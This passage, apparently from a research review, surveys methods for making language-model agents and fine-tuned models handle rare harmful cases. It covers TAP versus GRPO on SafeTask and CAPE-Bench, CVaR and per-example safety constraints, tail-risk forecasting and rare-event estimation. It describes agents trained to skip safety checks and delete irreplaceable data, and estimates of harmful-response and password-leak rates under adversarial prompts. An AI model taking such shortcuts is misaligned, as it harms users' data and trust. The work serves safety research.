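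In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called SafeTask around this conflict. It has 1,295 tool-use tasks from 64 areas of business, and every request is harmless. In one task, a user asks an agent to retire three old database tables. Usually nothing depends on them, but in 10% of runs they hold 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else and can't be recovered after deletion. The request and the tool descriptions are the same either way, so the agent has to run a check to find out. The shortcut takes two tool calls in almost every task, while the careful path takes a median of seven. On average, a hazard is present in 12.4% of runs.

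The researchers also adapted CAPE-Bench, in which paired tasks differ only in one hidden fact, such as who owns a file. They assumed that the hazard would be present in 10% of deployment runs but included it in 40% of training runs to give the model more examples of it. To correct for this, they weighted each risky run by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and each safe run by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, so risky runs still made up 10% of the total weight in the objective.

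On both benchmarks, the reward gives credit for finishing the task and subtracts for harm, tool calls and checks. Dong and colleagues set these values so that the shortcut would score higher on average, by 0.10 on CAPE-Bench and by 0.03 to 0.30 on SafeTask. A catastrophe on SafeTask typically scores −0.7, while finishing the task is worth 1 before deductions. The experiments therefore show what happens when a reward has this flaw, but not how often real rewards have it.

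GRPO optimised the reward it was given, and in all three models that Dong and colleagues trained, it raised the share of risky runs that ended in harm. For Qwen3-8B, that share rose from 31.2% to 86.3% on CAPE-Bench.

### Why larger penalties failed

GRPO standardises rewards within each group of rollouts, which cancels the size of the penalty. Take a group of 8 with one violation and seven equal successes, and let the violation score L less than a success. The violation is then 7L/8 below the group's average and each success is L/8 above it, while the standard deviation is L√7/8. Dividing gives

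- −√7 ≈ −2.65 for the violation
- 1/√7 ≈ +0.38 for each success.

L has dropped out, so the scores are the same whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000.

The same arithmetic can give a precaution that barely lowers reward as low a score as a disaster. Suppose no rollout in the group causes harm, seven delete at once and one asks first. Asking is the worst result in the group, so it scores −2.65 even if its reward is only 0.01 lower than the others. A larger penalty for violations can't help, because no rollout committed one.

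Groups like this are common when the hazard is rare. With a 10% hazard, seven rollouts that delete immediately have a 48% chance of all avoiding a violation. Across all groups with one asking rollout, asking would score about −1.03 on average even with an unlimited penalty for violations, so training would make asking rarer. Larger groups are more likely to include a violation. With 32 rollouts, the number Dong and colleagues used, asking would average +0.10 for a 10% hazard but −0.94 for a 5% one.

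Dong and colleagues tested larger penalties on SafeTask by multiplying every negative reward by 4 or 8. Harm still occurred in more than 94% of risky runs for all three models, and where it did fall, the agents weren't checking more. They also tried Lagrangian GRPO, which keeps increasing the weight on harm while the average harm rate is above a limit, but harm still occurred in 97% to 99% of risky runs at the end. Their ablation doesn't include a larger penalty without standardisation, the case where penalties should work in theory.

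### Giving the worst rollouts more weight

Their alternative, Tail-Aware Post-training (TAP), replaces average reward with a measure of how a risk-averse person would value the agent's behaviour. It assumes that this person's satisfaction with a reward r is −e^(−κr), where a larger κ means a stronger dislike of bad outcomes. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed reward that would satisfy the person as much as the gamble:

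CE = −(1/κ) × log E[e^(−κr)],

where E is the average over outcomes. With κ = 2, deleting at once has a certainty equivalent of 0.47. Asking first has no risk, so its certainty equivalent is simply 0.7. This person would want the agent to ask, although deleting has the higher average.

To train on this measure, TAP needs to know how the certainty equivalent changes when a rollout becomes more likely. Differentiating shows that the change is proportional to

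1 − e^(−κr)/E[e^(−κr)].

TAP estimates the average in the denominator from the group of G rollouts and replaces each reward with its standardised score z. With κ = 2, rollout i gets the score

A_i = 1 − G × w_i, where w_i = e^(−2z_i) / Σ_j e^(−2z_j).

The weights w add up to 1, so the scores add up to zero. Because each weight grows exponentially as the reward falls, the worst rollouts dominate the update.

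If a group has only two reward levels, TAP just scales up GRPO's scores. The violation and the seven successes above would get −6.87 and +0.98, which are both 2.6 times as large as before. With three levels, TAP can reverse the sign. Take a group of 8 from the disk-space example, in which one rollout deletes needed files, one asks first and six delete safely:

| Rollout | Reward | GRPO | GRPO, penalty × 8 | TAP |
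|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes needed files | −0.5 | −2.59 | −2.64 | −6.84 |
| Asks first | 0.7 | −0.15 | +0.22 | +0.94 |
| Deletes safely (each of six) | 1.0 | +0.46 | +0.40 | +0.98 |

GRPO discourages asking even in this group, where deleting caused harm. TAP rewards asking almost as much as a lucky deletion and penalises the harmful deletion far more.

Standardising rewards before applying the exponential keeps the preference for caution from weakening. As training makes an agent's rollouts more alike, their rewards vary less, so the same κ would have less effect on raw rewards. When Dong and colleagues left out this step, harm on SafeTask was 99.6% for Gemma-3-4B, compared with 56.9% under full TAP. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-8B, at 71.9% compared with 66.5%.

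However, standardisation also makes TAP insensitive to the absolute size of a loss. Once a penalty is large enough to dominate its group, making it larger hardly changes the scores, so a serious mistake and a catastrophe can score about the same. TAP also penalises a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary more heavily than GRPO does. If one rollout asks first in a group of 8 with no violation, it scores −6.87.

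Whether TAP strengthens a precaution can therefore depend on how often the model already takes it. In the disk-space example with groups of 32, asking scores −0.26 on average if one rollout in the group asks, and +0.46 if three do. Asking has the better certainty equivalent in both cases, so the negative score comes from estimating it within small groups. When 40% of training runs contain the hazard, almost every group includes a risky run. This may partly explain why TAP reduced harm somewhat more on CAPE-Bench than on SafeTask for all three models.

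### How well TAP worked

The table gives the share of risky runs that ended in harm. The cautious prompt told the untrained model to check that an action was safe before changing or deleting data.

| Benchmark and model | Before this training | Cautious prompt | GRPO | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeTask, Qwen3-8B | 91.6% | 85.5% | 99.7% | 66.5% |
| SafeTask, OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% | 80.0% | 99.3% | 81.6% |
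| SafeTask, Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% | 70.5% | 99.0% | 56.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Qwen3-8B | 31.2% | 35.5% | 86.3% | 0.0% |
| CAPE-Bench, OLMo-3-7B | 34.4% | 37.6% | 86.1% | 27.9% |
| CAPE-Bench, Gemma-3-4B | 50.6% | 51.4% | 98.6% | 25.4% |

TAP always did better than GRPO and the starting model, but the agents were still far from safe on SafeTask. With hazards at their normal rate, Qwen3-8B had a 59.8% chance of causing harm at least once in 16 runs of the same request after TAP, compared with 87.0% after GRPO. For OLMo-3-7B, TAP did slightly worse than asking the untrained model to be careful. On CAPE-Bench, though, the cautious prompt made all three models a little less safe.

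TAP made the agents safer without making them refuse to work. After TAP, Qwen3-8B asked for permission in almost every CAPE-Bench run and completed 94.9% of the tasks that had no hazard, compared with 85.9% after GRPO. OLMo-3-7B completed 74.6% after TAP and 84.6% after GRPO, the largest loss in the study. Dong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on retail tasks in which a customer might withdraw a request when asked to confirm it. On these tasks, harm was 51.2% before training, 55.2% after GRPO and 3.1% after TAP.

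The 0.0% result on CAPE-Bench comes from a narrow test. Qwen3-8B was trained on four task templates and tested on new pairs from the same four. Dong and colleagues kept only templates on which the untrained model took the careful path at least 5% of the time when there was no hazard. The result therefore shows that TAP can make an existing precaution reliable, but not that it can teach a precaution the model almost never takes. The result also comes from a single training run, as do most of the others.

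TAP had little effect on general instruction-following, but Gemma-3-4B got worse at detecting when none of its tools applied to a question. Its accuracy fell from 50.8% to 37.5% on one set of such questions and from 57.0% to 42.4% on another.

In a simpler experiment, Dong and colleagues had GRPO and TAP choose between shares, short-term government bills and cash, using US returns from 1927 to 2025. GRPO chose shares, which returned an average of 12.2% a year. TAP chose the bills, which returned 3.3% but avoided large losses in bad years. Many long-term investors would find TAP's choice too cautious. The two methods agreed when choosing between planting dates for maize, where one date was best both on average and in bad years.

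### Three other ways to limit bad cases

Other methods limit a different quantity. Suppose developers fine-tune a model and then measure how much its loss has risen on each of 100 safety examples. In case A, the loss rises by 0.2 on five examples and doesn't change on the others. In case B, it rises by 0.2 on four examples and by 5 on a fifth.

| What the objective controls | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
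| Average rise | 0.01 | 0.058 |
| Average over the worst 5% | 0.2 | 1.16 |
| Share of examples that rise by more than 0.1 | 5% | 5% |
| Largest rise | 0.2 | 5 |

A limit of 0.06 on the average would allow both cases. A limit on the share of degraded examples would treat them as equally bad, because it counts failures but ignores their size.

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, trained models mainly on their lowest-scoring responses. The average score over a chosen worst fraction of responses is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). Training starts with full batches, so that the model can learn from successes, and then gradually drops the better responses until only the chosen fraction remains.

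They asked GPT-2 to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, its average sentiment score was −2.61 before fine-tuning, −1.16 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −0.44 after the risk-averse version. Results varied considerably between the three training runs. In a single run with the larger GPT-J, the score was −1.51 after ordinary reinforcement learning and −1.11 after the risk-averse version. The risk-averse method also did better at continuing toxic text harmlessly. It slightly raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 44.3 to 47.4 for GPT-2.

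Chaudhary and colleagues picked the worst responses from batches that mixed many prompts, so their method concentrates on difficult prompts. That helps with a rare context in which the model usually does badly. TAP compares rollouts for the same request, which is more useful when the model usually handles a request well but occasionally fails disastrously.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead define the worst fraction separately for each prompt. They use the formula

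CVaR = max over η of { η − (1/α) × E[max(η − r, 0)] },

where α is the fraction and η is a cutoff that a small network learns to predict. This usually did better than sorting the responses and keeping the worst. Their method also trains one model whose level of caution users can adjust without retraining it.

Their tests with a 70-million-parameter model show that a narrow focus can improve the worst responses but lower the average across a wider group. On film reviews, they compared models trained on the worst 10% and the worst 90% of responses. The narrower focus raised the average probability of a positive tone from 0.29 to 0.66 among the worst 20% of responses, but lowered it from 0.89 to 0.79 among the worst 80%. The results varied widely between runs. On a task that scored responses for harmfulness, the narrower focus improved both averages.

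*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) allows at most 5% of safety examples to degrade during fine-tuning. An example counts as degraded if its log loss rises by more than 0.1, which means that the probability of the safe response has fallen by about a tenth or more.

Counting examples gives no gradient, because a tiny change in the model usually leaves the count unchanged. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with an upper bound, in which an example whose loss rises by d contributes

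max(1 + 10 × (d − 0.1), 0).

A rise of 0.1 counts as one violation and a rise of 1 counts as ten, so in practice this method takes severity into account. At each step, the program makes the ordinary fine-tuning update if that update is compatible with the cap. Otherwise, it changes the update as little as possible to make it compatible.

They tested this by fine-tuning models on data in which half the examples were harmful. These are the results when the other half consisted of school mathematics problems:

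| Model | Harmful responses before | After ordinary fine-tuning | With the cap | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

The cap kept harmful responses near their earlier level, but on two of the three models it prevented much of the improvement in mathematics. On two easier classification tasks, it usually lowered accuracy by only a few points. It also requires a separate set of safety examples and roughly doubles the time per training step.

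A cap on degradation can only preserve the behaviour that a model starts with. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to 55.3% of the test prompts as released and to 78.6% after Entesari and Fazlyab's initial safety training, and the cap then kept the rate at about 78.6%. The evidence that the cap controls the worst cases especially well is mixed. Qwen-3.5-9B's estimated harm at the 90th percentile of prompts rose from 0.78 to 0.86 after the mathematics training. Two rival methods did better on this measure, though the model learned less mathematics with them. The main comparison didn't include a version of the same method that limits the average instead, so it's hard to tell how much the cap itself contributed.

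**Every example.** Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, set a separate limit for each training example. In their safety experiment, the model had to refuse every unsafe prompt with at least a certain probability and every safe prompt with at most a certain probability. If example i has constraint loss ℓ_i and limit ε, training weights it by

max(0, λ_i + 2c × (ℓ_i − ε)),

where c is a constant and λ_i is a multiplier that grows for as long as the example exceeds its limit. A refusal that the model finds hard to learn therefore gets more and more weight, whatever probability the model gives it. A limit on the average uses one multiplier for all examples, which is too much for the easy ones and too little for the hard ones.

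Among the 5% of test prompts with the largest violations, the average violation was 0.09 with separate limits and 0.31 with a limit on the average. The model with separate limits also stayed closer to the helpful model it was meant to imitate. In a search-ranking task, a tighter limit on the average and a larger fixed penalty both lowered typical violations but left the largest ones in place.

With separate limits, a 7B Llama model refused all the unsafe test prompts, and its win rate on a helpfulness test fell by 5%. Reaching the same refusal rate with an average limit or other methods lowered the win rate by 9%. On another set of unsafe prompts, a classifier judged 96% of the model's responses harmless.

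Strict limits cause problems when an example is mislabelled or its limit can't be met, because the example's multiplier keeps growing. Hounie and colleagues therefore also tested a version that lets an example exceed its limit in exchange for a penalty. The resulting model was closer to the helpful one, but the share of harmless responses fell from 96% to 77% or 60%, depending on the penalty. Deciding which examples deserve an exception means distinguishing label errors from behaviours the model has yet to learn, which is a long-standing difficulty.

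### When can training control the worst cases?

Changing the objective helps only if the model can find behaviour that is both safe and useful. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied this in simulated robots with a safety budget of 25 cost points per episode. A robot that incurred no points in 90 episodes and 100 points in each of another 10 would average 10 points, well within the budget, even though its worst tenth of episodes each reached four times the budget.

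The first experiments tested five standard algorithms that limit average cost, on three tasks in which a robot moves among hazards. In the worst tenth of episodes, the average cost was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. The next experiments tested four stronger kinds of constraint on navigation among dense hazards, in 38 training runs. As the constraints tightened, the robots stopped doing the task before their worst episodes came within the budget.

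Their own method, which penalises the predicted worst costs of each action, did better on locomotion tasks than on navigation tasks. In locomotion, where a robot incurs cost by moving too fast, it kept the worst tenth of episodes within the budget in every run on three of four tasks, and in four of five runs on the other. In navigation, it failed on all four tasks. On one of them, the cost averaged 20 across all episodes but 204 across the worst tenth.

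An objective aimed at the worst cases wasn't always necessary. On two locomotion tasks, a version of the method that penalised only average cost was also safe in every run. Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference between the task families to how often a robot can be both safe and successful in an episode. On one locomotion task, all the trained robot's episodes were safe, and most earned a high reward. On one navigation task, only 7% were safe, and on another, the safe episodes achieved almost nothing.

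These frequencies come from robots that had already been trained, so they partly reflect the result they are meant to explain. The comparison also can't separate the frequency of safe episodes from other differences between running and navigating. When Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in one navigation task, the worst costs generally rose with the number of hazards, but no setting was safe, and each had only one training run. If their explanation is right, a developer should check before training whether the model ever completes the task safely. Dong and colleagues in effect did this when they selected templates for CAPE-Bench.

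All these methods work only if the data includes the failure, or at least the situation that leads to it. A training run on SafeTask contains 40 × 16 × 32 = 20,480 episodes, so a disaster that happens once in 100,000 episodes has only a 19% chance of appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the worst fraction contains only lesser failures, and TAP treats a check against the disaster as wasted effort and trains the agent to skip it. Limits on individual safety examples don't require the disaster to happen during training, but somebody has to write an example of the right precaution. Developers can also plant a hazard, as Dong and colleagues did on CAPE-Bench, but only if they have thought of it. Estimating how often unseen failures will occur is a separate problem.

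## How can a neglected behaviour be detected?

A developer who knows which context matters can test for a neglected behaviour with a few hundred prompts. Without that knowledge, detection is much harder. Average scores can improve while the behaviour disappears, and ruling out a rare failure by plain sampling takes tens of thousands of runs. Newer methods can estimate or forecast much rarer failures, but most will still miss a failure if their test inputs leave out the situation that causes it.

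### How averages hide the loss

Suppose one training example in 1,000 shows a refusal in a rare context, and responses average 50 tokens. If the probability of "Sorry" in that context falls from 2% to 0.01%, the log loss on that token rises by 5.3. The average loss over all tokens rises by about 0.0001. An improvement of 0.001 per token elsewhere would be about ten times as large and would hide the change.

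Average reward and safety scores can also hide a neglected behaviour. If one test prompt in 1,000 comes from the rare context, refusals there could fall from 90% to zero while refusals on the other prompts rise from 97% to 98%. The overall score would still rise from 97.0% to 97.9%.

Testing each prompt only once misses rare harmful responses. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful response to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%.

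Those last two figures depend heavily on the model that judged the responses. If each request was sampled 10,000 times, a judge that wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000 would flag 63% of requests at least once, even if the tested model never failed. For very rare failures, a developer therefore has to check the flagged responses as well as count them.

### How many clean runs are enough?

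If a model fails with probability p on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound after n clean runs:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs with no failures. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. Even then, the true rate could be close to 1 in 10,000, which would mean about 1,000 failures in 10 million uses.

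Measuring a rate takes far more runs than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes 10 million runs.

The bound applies to the average rate over the inputs the developer tested. If a context makes up 1 in 10,000 uses, 30,000 ordinary runs will include it about three times. A developer who can write prompts for that context needs 300 clean runs to bound the failure rate within it at 1%. Collecting 300 cases from ordinary use would take about 3 million conversations. If the refusal depends on its first word, the developer can also read that word's probability directly from the model and detect a fall from 2% to 0.01% without sampling.

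Replaying real conversations is the most direct way to get realistic inputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations and had a newer model write the next response. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations over four releases. Predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour correlated strongly (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). But for GPT-5.4 the predictions were no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's, and one behaviour was 21 times as common as predicted.

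Williams and colleagues' threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, so about 300 cases in 10 million uses could go undetected. They consider traditional stress tests crucial for rarer risks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also presents simulated deployment as an addition to targeted evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures.

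### Forecasting failures from near misses

A prompt that produces a harmful response once in a million attempts looks perfectly safe in an ordinary test, but its failure probability still carries information. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such probabilities to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

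1. Draw a set of test queries and measure each one's elicitation probability p, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. To forecast the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back to a probability.

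The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. In the far tail of many distributions, log S falls almost linearly as the score rises.

Suppose that among 1,000 queries the tenth highest elicitation probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000, with the others on the line between them. On this line, −log p shrinks by a third each time the queries become ten times rarer:

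| Share of queries | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |

The forecast also gives the chance that at least one response in a deployment will be harmful, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n). This chance can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous.

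Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 72% across all the numbers of queries they tried. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. In a smaller test that sampled whole responses, the method correctly predicted whether any query would exceed a probability of 50% in three cases out of four.

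The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten highest scores show the shape of the tail. Neither assumption is safe for a rare context. If the context makes up 1 in 10,000 queries, there is a 90% chance that a test set of 1,000 won't include it. The line would then describe only ordinary queries.

### Training a model to be forecastable

That kind of error is common in practice. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the worst case for all eleven models. Some forecast error is due to chance, since a small test set may contain unusually safe or risky prompts. The rest depends on the model, whose highest scores may curve away from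 the line or come from a kind of prompt that the test set lacks.

Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model to make the forecast more accurate. At each step, the program randomly splits a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. It forecasts the deployment's highest scores from the test set and uses the squared error as the training loss. Training can reduce this loss by making the model more dangerous, so that ordinary prompts score as badly as the worst ones. To discourage this, the main version of the method ignores any gradient that would raise a risk score. In a trial without that safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

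In the main password experiment, 0.32% of the prompts were strong adversarial attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The method cut the squared forecast error on new passwords about 60-fold, compared with less than sixfold for training that only lowered the risk. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely. In a grid navigation task with rare traps, the method cut the error 14-fold, about as much as ordinary training to maximise reward did. On the toxic prompts, early attempts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version cut the error about threefold.

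These gains don't solve the problem of an unknown context. The training data contained the adversarial prompts and the traps, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested the models only on new examples of the same kinds. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

Low-probability estimation aims to measure how often a model produces an output that is too rare for plain sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a given token would be the top prediction of tiny models, with one to four layers, on random inputs. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

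Their best methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare output more common and then corrects for this with importance weights, as in the rare-event simulation described earlier. They also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolating to the rare output, which was less accurate than importance sampling but better than plain sampling.

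Importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the output. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that for the rarest outputs it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. They also found that the best method depended on how serious each kind of error was. When underestimates were much worse than overestimates, as they may be in a safety audit, a method that tended to overestimate could outperform a less biased one.

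Later work applied the idea to the responses a model might give to one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues changed a model's internal activity to make harmful responses more common, then corrected for this with importance weights. This matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) changed the model's parameters instead and estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million in their simplest setting, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting training. They tested it only on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters.

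An estimate can look precise and still be far too low. Suppose an agent can destroy a database by two routes, with probabilities of one in a million and nine in a million. If the altered model takes the first route half the time and almost never takes the second, estimates from 1,000 samples will consistently be about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. Yang and colleagues warn that you can't tell from the weights of observed samples whether the method has missed other routes to failure.

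*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reduces this danger by sampling only from the original model. The method pauses partly written responses, makes extra copies of the promising ones and adjusts their weights to keep the estimate unbiased. The gain was smaller, with the best version needing roughly half as many samples as plain sampling for an event with a probability of about one in 80,000. A version guided only by the harm score needed more samples than plain sampling.

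All three methods hold the prompt fixed, so they suit a model that fails occasionally in every context, like model B in the first section. Models A and C fail often, but only in a rare context. A few samples would expose either one if the developer had the right prompt, so the developer has to search across prompts. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking paraphrases of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude.

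Searching over prompts works well when failures cluster around particular inputs. Kim and colleagues varied the names and numbers in mathematics problems and found that 82% of one model's failures on one problem occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By learning to sample such inputs more often, they could measure failure rates with up to 156 times fewer runs. Among models that all scored above 99.9%, failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4.

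*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) searches for rare behaviour without access to a model's internals, so its method also works on commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The method moves in steps towards prompts that produce more extreme behaviour, then multiplies the probabilities of the steps to estimate how rare that behaviour is. For example, four steps with a probability of one in ten each reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. The paper measures excessively long or repetitive responses to artificial prompts, so its rates can be used to compare models but not to predict how often failures will occur in real use.

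### An experiment to isolate the objective

None of these methods shows why a behaviour is missing. The cause could be the loss, a shortage of examples or a rule the model can't learn. An experiment to separate these causes would have to vary the rarity of the context and the starting probability of the response independently.

An invented rule would make a good test, because the model could not have learned it already. Suppose a model answers requests for a fictional company's records and must refuse if the requester's permit has expired. Each example with an expired permit would be paired with a near-identical example in which the permit is valid and the model should comply. Of the 100,000 examples in a training set, either 1,000, 100 or 10 would involve expired permits.

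A short preliminary round of training would produce three versions of the same model, which refuse these requests 10%, 1% or 0.01% of the time. The rate would be the same for valid and expired permits, so this round wouldn't teach the rule. Each version would then train on identical data with log loss, the a = 0.5 loss, DFT and DFT with frozen weights. Three context frequencies, three starting probabilities and four losses make 36 combinations. Five runs of each would help separate the effect of the loss from chance, which caused large differences between runs in the experiments on admitting failure. The researchers should choose each loss's learning rate using only ordinary tasks, to avoid tuning it to the refusals.

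The one-logit model predicts that DFT will take about 4 times as long as log loss to reach 50% refusals when refusals start at 10%, and nearly 1,000 times as long when they start at 0.01%. In the model, these ratios don't depend on how rare the context is. Shared parameters will make this pattern less clear in a real network, but the gap between the losses should still depend mainly on the starting probability.

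After training, the researchers would measure the total probability of all refusal openings on at least 300 new requests with expired permits and, to measure over-refusal, 300 with valid ones. A model that refuses 95% of expired permits and 60% of valid ones has mostly learned to refuse requests in general, so a fair test would compare losses at similar rates of over-refusal. A second version of the experiment could put wrong answers in a few per cent of the ordinary examples, which is a case where likelihood weighting ought to help. Rejection sampling and GRPO would need a separate comparison on the same prompts, because they generate their own training responses.

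Another control would test the proposed cause directly by training the first word of each refusal with log loss, at full weight, and every other token with DFT. If this restores the refusals, DFT's small weight on the first word was responsible. If every loss fails with 10 examples and succeeds with 1,000, the model needed more data.

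## Can changes to the data or the weights bring rare behaviours back, and at what cost?

Developers can strengthen a neglected behaviour by giving its existing examples more weight or by adding new ones. In safety training, adding examples has helped more than reweighting, especially when the new examples correct the model's own mistakes. The main drawback is over-refusal, which rises sharply if the added examples are all refusals.

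### Dropping the examples that have improved most

Ordinary SFT goes on raising the probability of every training response, even one the model already writes easily. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, argue that this can take probability away from other useful responses, which later reinforcement learning then rarely samples. Their method, TailSFT, came out in August 2026 and works as follows:

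1. Before training, record the model's average log loss per token on every example.
2. At each step, draw a batch and compute how far each example's loss has fallen since the start.
3. Drop a chosen fraction of the batch, starting with the examples whose loss has fallen furthest.
4. Train on the rest with ordinary log loss.

The aim is better coverage, which means that a reasonable number of samples will include the useful responses. The coverage profile at scale N is

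Cov_N = the probability that π_D(y | x)/π(y | x) ≥ N,

where π is the model, π_D is the source of the training examples, and y is a response drawn from that source. Lower values are better. At N = 16, the profile counts responses that the model gives at most a sixteenth as often as the source does.

If the source always refuses some request and the model refuses it 2% of the time, the ratio is 50. The refusal is then poorly covered at N = 16 but well covered at N = 100. However, the profile is an average, so a rare context hardly affects it. Requests that make up 0.1% of prompts add at most 0.1 percentage points.

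Because developers rarely know π_D, Malladi and colleagues used Pass@16 to measure coverage. They fine-tuned the base model OLMo-3 7B on one mathematics dataset and three coding datasets, which gave 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark. Compared with ordinary SFT, TailSFT raised Pass@16 in 15 combinations and lowered it in three. Single-attempt accuracy rose in nine of the 18 and fell in the other nine. The table includes the largest Pass@16 gain in each subject and all three decreases.

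| Benchmark (training data) | Single attempt, SFT → TailSFT | Pass@16, SFT → TailSFT |
|---|---|---|
| CruxEval-O (BigCode) | 4.2% → 13.2% | 24.2% → 41.0% |
| AIME (OpenMathInstruct-2) | 3.7% → 4.0% | 15.2% → 18.3% |
| OMEGA-500 (OpenMathInstruct-2) | 6.6% → 6.5% | 32.8% → 32.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (OpenCodeInstruct) | 12.2% → 11.5% | 34.6% → 33.5% |
| HumanEval+ (OpenCodeInstruct) | 54.8% → 51.9% | 86.0% → 83.2% |

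The extra coverage helped later training. After GRPO, models that started from TailSFT had higher single-attempt accuracy in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. In the comparison with the largest gain, the TailSFT model had been 1.7 points behind before GRPO.

Malladi and colleagues also offer a way to predict when TailSFT will help. A developer takes the problems for which the starting model has a 5% to 95% chance of producing at least one correct solution in 16 attempts, and estimates how much coverage ordinary SFT loses and gains on them. Losses exceeded gains in 11 settings, and TailSFT improved coverage in ten of these and left it almost unchanged in the other. It also helped in several settings where SFT gained more than it lost. Applied to refusals, this test would exclude any prompt that the starting model refuses less than about 0.3% of the time.

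These results are all about capabilities, and TailSFT's rule could keep a rare refusal rare. It drops the examples that have improved most, whatever their current probability. Suppose the probability of the opening of a ten-token refusal rises from 0.01% to 1%. The average loss per token falls by 0.46, compared with 0.12 for an ordinary answer whose tokens each rise from 80% to 90%. TailSFT would drop the refusal first, although the model still refuses only once in 100 attempts. The refusal would stay rare without a second stage of reinforcement learning that rewards it. Such a stage could make refusals more common, because they would appear in its rollouts 100 times as often as before.

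### Giving unlikely targets more weight

Focal loss, which researchers developed for image datasets with very unequal classes, reverses DFT's preference for likely tokens. For a target with probability p, it is

−(1 − p)^γ × log p,

where a larger γ gives less weight to easy targets. Li and colleagues classify it as more prior-averse than log loss. The push on the target's logit is

(1 − p)^γ × (1 − p − γ p log p).

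| Target's probability | Log loss | Focal loss (γ = 2) | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0.0099 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.09 |

Focal loss works mainly by reducing the push on likely targets, and it barely increases the push on unlikely ones. In the 51-token refusal that begins with "Sorry" at probability 0.02, "Sorry" would account for 88% of the total push under focal loss, compared with 16% under log loss.

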